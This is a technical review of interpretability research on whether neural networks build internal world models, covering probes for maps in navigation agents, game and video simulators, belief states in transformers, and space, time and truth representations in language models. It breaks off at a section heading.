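Wijmans and colleagues trained a nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan of the free space within 2.5 metres of an agent's path, using only the agent's memory at the end of the run. In houses new to both the agent and the decoder, the area shared by the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5% of the area covered by at least one of them. The memory of an agent with random weights, moved along the same paths, gave an overlap of 12.5%.

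The decoder sometimes drew walls that the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor, partly because it had learned from its training data what houses look like. The untrained memory is also a weak baseline. Any spot the agent has crossed must be free, so a decoder given only the list of past positions could draw part of the plan even if the agent's memory contained no map.

In another experiment, which involved no drawing, Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's final memory after it had reached its goal, copied it into a second agent, and gave that agent the same route. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points above the first agent's. Part of that gain came from leaving out routes on which the first agent had failed. On the same test, second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained agent, scored about 13 points lower than those with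 the trained memory. The copied memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it must contain more than a list of moves to repeat.

When Wijmans and colleagues used the agent's memory to decode where it had been up to 256 steps earlier, the errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves. This helps explain why the second agent took shortcuts. They also tried to decode maps from agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of any, although these agents received more information. They argue that an agent with a camera can succeed with simpler strategies, so training does not push it to build a map.

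### Simulators of video games

Some networks learn to simulate an environment, so that an agent can practise inside the simulation. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. The true positions and scores came from the game's own memory. For Breakout, the best layers gave these R² values:

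| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence about the simulators, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. Only the ball leaves room for improvement over the pixel probe, and probably less than it appears from the table. The ball is visible in the frame, so the pixel probe's R² far below zero means that the probe overfitted thousands of pixel values. A small image network trained to find the ball would give a higher baseline. In IRIS, the part that turns frames into tokens already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's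 horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of probe. At one of DIAMOND's later stages, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. This is weak evidence, because a shift along almost any direction that affects the output would produce the same pattern, and Zhang does not report a comparison with random directions. The experiment also did not test whether the predicted ball moved to the position the shift implied. The Othello edits passed a test of this kind, because they produced the legal moves of a specific different board.

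An accurate probe does not guarantee that a simulator is useful for planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares its simulator with another, PLDM, on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. Probes recovered the agent's position from the new simulator at least as well as from PLDM, but planning with the new simulator worked less well.

### Motion in video

A single frame shows a ball's position, but working out its speed takes at least two frames, and working out the strength of gravity takes at least three. Trying to decode speed and gravity from a network's activations therefore tests whether the network combines observations over time.

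Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for physical information in three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which learn to remove noise from compressed videos. They simulated 200 clips each of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, added noise, and recorded the activations as the models processed the noisy clips. They then fitted ridge probes to the activations at the ball's location and, as a baseline, to the model's input at the same location.

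To test whether the models combine information across frames, researchers probed one moment of the clip at a time. Probes on a single video frame predicted speed and gravity no better than chance. One time step of the compressed video without noise covers several frames, and probes on it predicted gravity with an R² of 0.07 to 0.12. Probes on the models' activations for one such step reached 0.41 to 0.81, so the models must have used information from other parts of the clip.

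A probe could decode a rolling ball's motion from the activations of the video generation models Wan and CogVideoX even when the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal and a probe on the input did no better than chance. Kneifl and colleagues write that the models add information beyond their input. The models increase the usable information, but they cannot add Shannon information about a particular clip, so the noisy input must still contain traces of the motion.

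Activations from before a collision also contained information about the ball's speed afterwards. Probes on these activations scored 51% to 80% as high as probes on activations from after the collision. Attention in these models covers the entire clip, including later frames, so this result is not evidence of forecasting.

Kneifl and colleagues tested the probes on scenes with a different background, object, camera angle or number of balls. They first used ten new videos to rescale the predictions. The median R² stayed high for Wan (0.88) and CogVideoX (0.91) but fell from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora, whose probes may have relied on details of the original scenes.

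They also steered the models during video generation. They chose starting noise from which the ball would roll left, and pushed the activations along the probe direction for "right". In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than a text prompt asking for that direction did. The prompt worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in 4% or fewer for the other two. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. They could not steer other quantities, such as speed, in this way.

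*RigidBench* (2026) also probed Wan, with partly different results. A linear probe could decode objects' positions and whether they were in contact from the first block of layers onward, but velocity was hard to decode at any depth. The results may differ because *RigidBench* tested velocity at a single instant, while many of the speeds that Kneifl and colleagues tested stay constant for much of a clip.

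Depth has a clearer effect in video encoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that speed can be decoded from the early layers, but the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes begin to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those where an object vanishes. In the V-JEPA 2 encoders, the probes' accuracy rises from about 50% to between 85% and 95%.

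The network appears to compute direction by comparing neighbouring places and moments. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby positions in the layers around that depth, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, but accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed.

When Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction encoded in the activations, shifting the activations along a single probe direction left errors of more than 80 degrees. Shifting them along all of the dozens of directions that carried the information reduced the error to less than half a degree. They measured the result by decoding the direction again, not by looking at the model's predictions, so the experiment shows how widely the information is spread but not whether the model uses it.

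### Belief states

Sometimes an observer cannot determine the state of the environment from its observations, however well it combines them. It can at best assign a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Suppose a hidden process is in state A or state B and emits a symbol at each step. In A, the symbol is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. In B, it is 1 with probability 0.6. After each symbol, the process switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but not the current state starts with a probability of 0.5 for each and then sees a 1:

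| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the symbol | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multiplied by the probability of a 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Divided by the total, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After a possible switch | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last line for A is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The same update works for any number of states. If η is the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting the symbol x while moving from one given state to another, then the new belief is

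η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The probability of A depends on the order of the symbols. It is 0.47 after the sequence 1, 0 but 0.39 after 0, 1, because the process has had less time to change since the more recent symbol.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. The transformers never received the states or the rules. For every input sequence, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct probability of each state, then fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to these probabilities.

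One process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. Each belief about the current state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still recovered it when tested on the rest. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the middle of the triangle.

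However, a network that only predicted the next symbol could pass these tests. In the two-state example, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.2 × P(A) + 0.6 × P(B). Since P(A) and P(B) add up to 1, the belief can be calculated from a correct prediction. The same is largely true of Mess3, where beliefs that are far apart lead to very different predictions.

A second process distinguishes beliefs about the hidden state from predictions of the next symbol. It emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. Suppose one observer knows that a round has just ended, and another knows that a round has just begun with a 1. Both expect 0 and 1 equally for the next symbol, but their beliefs about the hidden state differ. After seeing that symbol, the second observer can predict the following one with certainty, while the first still expects 0 and 1 equally. Shai and colleagues measured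 the distances between the transformer's decoded beliefs for each pair of belief states. These distances matched those between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and those between the correct next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer therefore encodes more about the hidden process than it needs to predict the next symbol.

For this process, the regression recovered the full belief only from the activations of all layers together. A probe on the last layer alone would have suggested that the transformer did not represent the belief. The last layer has to support only the next prediction, so it can merge beliefs that lead to the same prediction.

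These processes have only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so they do not claim to have shown that the transformer performs Bayesian updates.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer could compute a belief. The exact update processes the symbols one at a time, but an attention step reads all earlier tokens at once and adds up their separate contributions. The paper therefore proposes an approximation that takes how far each symbol alone would move the belief from its starting value, shrinks that shift the further back the symbol is, and adds up the results.

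In the two-state example, a 1 on its own lowers the probability of A by 0.20, and a 0 raises it by 0.13. Each later step shrinks a shift to 80% of its previous size. After the sequence 1, 0, the approximation is 0.5 − 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.47, which matches the exact value to two decimals. After 0, 1, the approximation is 0.41 and the exact value is 0.39. For a middle range of the process's settings, the geometry of the transformer's intermediate activations closely matched this approximation. A probe for the exact belief would have scored lower on those activations, although the network was partway through computing that belief.

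### Layouts described in text

A language model has no senses, but its prompt can describe a place. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This result alone is weak evidence that the model represents space, because a probe that only recognised words such as "above" would score just as well.

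The arrangement of the probe directions is more informative. After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the data to three dimensions, the directions for opposite relations such as "left" and "right" were nearly opposite. The activation for "above and right" was also close to the sum of those for "above" and "right", with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 across four such combinations. Without the reduction, the average was only 0.40, so most of each activation does not follow this pattern. Some of the agreement could also come from the words rather than a representation of space, because "above and right" contains both words.

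They then added the directions to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of cases overall, and in every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5% of cases for "behind". Adding the direction just before the answer may simply make a word like "above" more likely, without changing any internal layout. A stronger test would use a relation that the text leaves unstated. If the text says that the cup is above the table and the lamp is above the cup, changing the cup's position in the activations should change the model's answer about where the lamp is relative to the table.

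### What the task needs

A network also may not need to represent the full layout. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses state abstraction theory to describe which parts of a state a task requires. An abstraction treats two states as the same if they differ only in ways that do not matter for a given purpose.

In their test, a language model reads which objects are in a row of containers and where they should end up, and then writes the steps to get there. Suppose it controls an agent standing at a basket that contains a letter it should pick up. The possible abstractions, from most to least detailed, are:

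| Purpose | What the model has to represent |
|---|---|
| Predicting the result of any action | The contents of every container, the agent's position and what it is holding, and the target layout |
| Knowing how good each action is | The agent's position, the objects within reach or in hand, the containers still to visit and the next object to handle |
| Choosing the best next action | The next object (the letter) and where it is (within reach) |

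Othello is poorly suited to separating these levels because the set of legal moves determines most of the board. Even a model that represents only what it needs to predict legal moves must therefore represent nearly the whole board.

Li, Cao and Cheung trained nonlinear probes on the activation at the last token. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100. For Mistral 7B, the results before and after extra training on the task were:

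| Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 59 | 99 |
| Objects within reach | 54 | 95 |
| Where the next object is | 46 | 92 |
| Next object to handle | 32 | 83 |
| Current contents of each container | 8 | 9 |
| Names of the containers | 18 | 18 |

Over the same training, the share of tasks the model solved rose from 2% to 92%. It learned to plan without representing the contents of all the containers at the token where it chooses its next action.

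A further experiment made the colours of objects relevant to the task. In the original task they did not matter, and probes could not recover them. In the new version, the model sometimes had to paint an object a different colour from its current one. After training on this version, a probe could partly tell which colours a nearby object did not have, with a score of 38, but a probe for the object's actual colour still scored only 2. The model thus represented colour in the form that the rule required, which a probe for the colour itself would have missed.

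A failed probe can therefore mean that the network left out something it did not need. Whether the information is gone depends on the architecture. The agents of Wijmans and colleagues have no record of the past outside their fixed-size memory, so a detour that is no longer in that memory is lost. In a transformer, information missing at one token may still be present at an earlier one. Llama 2 had not discarded the contents of the containers, since Li, Cao and Cheung recovered an object's container with a score of about 95 when they probed the tokens that name the object.

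## Where places are and when people lived

If a probe can read the ballpark's latitude from a language model's activations when the prompt is only "Fenway Park", the information comes either from clues in the name or from what the model learned in training. Researchers disagree about what the model has learned. Some argue that it has something like a map and a timeline. Others reply that it may only have learned which words tend to appear near each name, and that this is enough for a probe to predict roughly where a place is or when a person lived.

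### Coordinates from the last token of a name

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compiled six datasets of names, each with a location or a date. They ran every name through the Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a ridge probe at each layer. At 60% of the models' depth, the probes had these R² values on test names:

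| Dataset | Names | Example | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | 0.79 | 0.89 |
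| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | (full headlines) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer never raised the scores by more than 0.02. Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference, so the model retrieves the information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

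Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the world. They concluded that their results support the second view and that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

### Held-out countries

They also described a way in which their probes could succeed without any map. Suppose the activations contain one yes-or-no feature per country and nothing else about location. A probe could then compute

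latitude = Σ over countries of (latitude of the country's centre) × (1 if the place is in that country, otherwise 0).

If the network's activations encoded only each place's country, the probe would learn where the countries are from its training labels and put every place at the centre of the country it is in.

Such a probe could not locate a country that was missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out one country, US state, New York borough, century or shorter period at a time. Their error for each test name was the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for held-out countries, from 0.12 to 0.19 for states and from 0.26 to 0.43 for boroughs, but hardly changed for held-out centuries.

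The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. They concede that yes-or-no features that cross borders could produce the same result. For instance, a feature for "Spanish-speaking Andes" would let a probe trained on Peru and Ecuador place Bolivia.

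### What the spelling gives away

Names contain geographical clues that require no knowledge of the world. Garg measured how far these go by predicting the targets from counts of the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each name. With this as the floor, the probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models recover the following shares of the headroom between the floor and a perfect score:

| Dataset | Floor (R²) | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
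|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling accounts for more than half of the raw score for world places, but the probes still recover 63% to 77% of what spelling leaves unexplained in the world and US data. In the New York data, many names contain a borough or a number. The score from spelling alone has a confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37 there, so the larger model's 0.36 is within the interval and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's lead to suggest that language models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, but better use of clues in the names would explain the lead equally well.

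### Static embeddings in place of the model

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a richer alternative, in which a model learns only which words accompany a name. Places in the same region share languages, institutions and weather, and people of the same period share events and vocabulary. Such a model would therefore give similar activations to names from the same region or period, and a probe could turn that similarity into coordinates or dates.

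Static word embeddings contain this kind of information. Barenholtz replaced the activations for each world place and historical figure with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name, and kept the same probe and split into training and test names. Three sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. This makes averaged word vectors a modest baseline, no better than Garg's letter sequences, although the two tests covered slightly different names.

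To find out what such a probe might use, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western ones to the names of American universities. The similarity between a single word and a place's name correlated with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

Averaged vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Its training adjusts the vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The comparison covers the places and people that have such a vector, and includes Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model:

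| Representation | Coordinates, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
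| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For the year of death, the article vectors score slightly lower than Llama-2, but the difference is within the margin of error. For coordinates, Llama-2's score is about halfway between theirs and a perfect score. The gap is larger in median error. Pythia and the article vectors have the same average R², yet Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, which gives most of the weight to the worst predictions, so Pythia must be closer for most places and very wrong for some.

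The models' advantage arises during processing. The vectors that enter Llama-2's first layer, averaged over all tokens of a name, gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so combining the tokens is not enough to explain the advantage.

### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

Barenholtz argues that most of this advantage comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Using the average coordinates of the training places in each place's true country as the prediction gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2's probe reaches 0.88 for both on the same data. Only about 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so locating each town perfectly within its country could add no more than 0.04 to R². For years of death, which span nearly 3,000 years, predicting from the true century alone gives an R²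 that rounds to 1.00.

To measure ordering within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0.

| Representation | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude | Within centuries, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
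| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

When Barenholtz replaced the Llama-2 probe's prediction for each place with the average prediction for that place's country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Most of the variation the probe predicts within a country is therefore error.

These correlations understate what the activations contain. The probe minimises its squared error over the whole world, where confusing Belgium with Brazil adds far more error than confusing Antwerp with Liège. In a follow-up, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that the country label linearly predicts, then trained a new probe. Its R² for the coordinates was only about 0.01, but it ordered places within countries much better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what GloVe could predict beyond the country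 lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about position within a country, and averaged word vectors account for only part of it. For years within a century, removing what the century label predicts barely changed the correlation (from 0.12 to 0.13), and also removing what GloVe could predict lowered it to 0.03.

The US data, which Barenholtz did not analyse, also test ordering within a country. Llama-2 recovers most of the headroom on them, at least above the spelling floor. The same objection applies one level down, though, because a probe could do well by recognising the state. Sorting places into states is part of ordering them within a country, just as sorting them into countries is part of ordering them within a continent. A network with a map should order places at every scale. The evidence that Llama-2 does this is good at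 the scale of the world, fair within countries and absent within New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture lies between the two positions. They suggest that the model represents each place as a weighted combination of nearby reference points, drawn from coarse and fine sets. This would amount to a list of regions if there were few reference points, and would approach a map as their number grew.

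### Held-out continents

Barenholtz held out whole continents, because a held-out country still has neighbours in the training data that share much of its vocabulary. Every representation then did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors.

Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and held out one period at a time. The language models did better than the static vectors on this test, though not well. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, against −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors.

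The continent test is hard to pass even when a network contains a map, because a linear probe has to extrapolate far beyond the places it was trained on, and the network's coordinates may be curved. A theory of how word statistics produce maps explains this difficulty.

### How word statistics can produce a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Static embeddings approximately reproduce the table

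Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

which measures how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues assume that for places or dates, M depends only on the distance between them.

Take four towns, A to D, spaced evenly along a road, and suppose that M halves with each step:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
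| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An embedding stores the main patterns in this table. After centring, the strongest pattern gives the towns the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 (up to a common factor), while their true positions, measured from the middle of the road, are 3, 1, −1 and −3. A linear probe using only this number predicts the positions with an R² of 0.98. A weaker pattern has the values 1, −2, 2 and −1, and adding 1.4 times the first pattern to 0.2 times this one gives the positions exactly. The table records only how strongly the names are associated, not where the towns are.

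Karkada and colleagues prove a general version. For evenly spaced words on a continuum that wraps around, like the months of the year, each pattern is a sine or cosine wave along the continuum. If the slowest waves are the strongest, a linear probe can approximate position by adding up the first r waves. Its squared error shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many waves for a timeline and four times as many for a map. They also derive similar waves for continuums with two ends, such as historical years. For the 48 contiguous US states, a numerical version of the theory predicted slow waves across the map, and similar waves appeared in word embeddings and a language model.

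The layout depends on patterns across many words rather than on a few telling sentences. When Karkada and colleagues removed all information about which months occur together, embeddings trained on Wikipedia still arranged the months in a circle. Many other words, such as "ski", are seasonal, and their links to the months were enough to restore the order.

This result weakens the contrast between surface statistics and a map, because word statistics can contain a continuous layout. Decoding coordinates from a language model therefore does not show that the model has learned more than these statistics. But a layout learned from word statistics is still a map if the model can compute with it.

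The four towns also show why held-out regions are difficult. A probe that uses the strongest pattern and is trained only on B and C learns that a value of 1 means position 1. It then puts A at 2 instead of 3, which is in the right direction but too close to the middle, much like the held-out countries in Gurnee and Tegmark's test. This cannot fully explain the errors for held-out continents, because Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, which would put a typical American city in the longitudes of Asia.

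### Changing the location or the date

Static embeddings are a baseline for decoding. They cannot account for what happens to a model's answers when researchers change its activations.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In Llama-2-7B, they found one whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this neuron at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Setting a neuron aligned with a location probe to zero worsened predictions of climate codes most, such as the one for tropical savanna. Doing the same to another location neuron worsened predictions most where the next word was "Europe". Neurons that detect "tropical" or "European" would produce the same results, so these two cases are not evidence that the neurons represent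 coordinates rather than regions.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the activations for city names in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and had it complete sentences such as "Paris is located in the country of". Edits that moved the probe's prediction away from the true location cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while edits that moved it closer added only 0.2 points. The drop could come from general damage to the activations. In a more specific test, they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires and used a separate classifier to read the country from the last layer. Scores rose for South American countries and fell for Asian ones, but not by enough to change the answer. In both tests the output was a country, so a direction that encodes only country or region could have had the same effect.

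The evidence for dates is stronger. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, searched Llama-2-13B's activations for directions that vary with the model's answers about birth years. Seven directions together predicted the answers with an R² of 0.91. The researchers then added different amounts of a single direction to the activations and asked the model when a person was born. For the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, the answers ranged from 1880 to 2012. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the size of the edit had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the year in the answer. The same correlation for edits to the longitude of places was only 0.55.

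These edits also changed answers to questions about other properties. The average correlation was 0.85 for the property Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.58 for the others, such as population. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later. But part of each direction may encode "larger number", which would shift the answer to any numerical question.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used a test to which this explanation applies less well. They gave Llama-2-7B the beginning of a sentence, such as "Karl Popper was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They then took two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and swapped the components of their activations along a probe's direction. If the model uses that direction, its answer for the first person should change to the second person's decade.

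The result depended on the probe's penalty λ. In the coordinates of the data's principal components, a ridge probe gives each component the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a large weight from a chance correlation. With 8,000 people and a target of variance 1, a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real link to birth year typically gets a weight of about 1.1 if λ is 0, but only about 0.0001 if λ is 10,000.

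| Direction | Typical distance from the other person's decade after the swap |
|---|---|
| No swap | 3.7 decades |
| Probe without a penalty | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained on the effect of swaps | 2.5 decades |

The probe without a penalty still had an R² of about 0.62 on new people, although its direction had no effect on the answer. The ridge probe's direction had a clear effect, but the answer usually stopped well short of the other person's decade. Emneby and colleagues chose λ for this effect rather than for accuracy. A single direction may also be too simple. Modell (2026) fitted curved shapes to the same model's activations for places and dates in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. Emneby and colleagues report that moving along the curve for time also steers the year.

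Everyone in the swap experiment was born in the same century, so the model uses finer information than the century, and the ridge probe decodes it with an R² of about 0.72 on new people. Barenholtz's correlation of 0.12 within centuries comes from one probe covering nearly 3,000 years of history and many people about whom little has been written, so it does not show that Llama-2 does not order people within the twentieth century. But Emneby and colleagues did not compute a floor, and a first name alone often suggests a person's generation.

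### The strongest case for each side

The best argument for word associations is that article vectors, which involve no processing of the name, match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on years of death. High decoding accuracy on new names is therefore not enough to show that a model has a map. Barenholtz concedes that the comparison favours the article vectors. Each vector comes with the correct place or person already identified, whereas a language model has to work this out from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding has not shown a world model in language models, not that they lack one, and tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

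Two results together make the best argument for a map or timeline. Llama-2 orders places within countries beyond what averaged word vectors explain, and swapping a birth-year component shifts the model's answer within a century. The model therefore probably has an ordered, usable representation of time. There is stronger evidence that it orders places than that it uses this ordering, because edits have so far mainly changed which country it names.

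### An experiment to separate the two

Barenholtz proposes testing places or people whose described location or date conflicts with what their names and usual neighbours suggest. For example, a text could say that a town with a Polish-sounding name lies just north of Lyon. If a probe applied to a later mention of the town still places it in Poland, the probe is decoding the name's associations. If the probe places it near Lyon, the model has at least combined the name with the text, though it could have done so by copying the associations of "Lyon".

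Editing the activations would be more decisive. After removing the country label, as Barenholtz did, a researcher could use the directions that encode position within a country to shift a French town's encoded position 50 km east in steps, keeping it within its region. After each step, the researcher would ask the model how far the town is from dozens of other towns, and in what direction.

If the model uses a map, all its answers should shift gradually and agree on one new location. If it relies on regional associations, the answers should stay the same until the edit crosses into another region, then change along with answers about dialect or local food. Edits of the same size in random directions would control for general damage, and asking about the town's population would test whether the direction only encodes larger numbers.

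## Whether a statement is true

A truth probe reads the activation for a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers usually take the activation at the full stop, the last token. A probe that worked for every kind of statement could flag a model's false answers when the model's activations represent them as false.

Truth is a harder target than a game board, because so many other properties go along with it. True sentences tend to match common opinion, the model tends to assign them a high probability, and within one dataset they may share particular words. Negation separates some of these properties:

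| Statement | True? | Are the city and country closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to it. For plain statements about cities, the correlation was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

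Common opinion is harder to separate from truth. Many people wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a probe classifies this claim as true, it may be detecting popular belief, or it may be correctly reading a model that has learned the wrong fact. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that their results can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

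### The difference of means

Their preferred probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements, μ⁻, from that of the true ones, μ⁺, and scores a new activation x, measured from the overall average, by

score = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)·x.

A positive score means "true". Take the four activations on which max-margin training went wrong earlier, now with truth as the target:

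| Statement | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 1 |
| true | 3 | −1 |
| false | −1 | −1 |
| false | −3 | 1 |

The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the probe's direction is (4, 0), which gives the second entry no weight. Max-margin training gave both entries equal weight. If the data are unbalanced, the difference of means also gives the second entry some weight. With three copies each of the first and third rows, the averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and the direction becomes (3, 1). The method therefore avoids one source of error, but a cue that correlates with truth in the training data still affects it.

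### A search without labels

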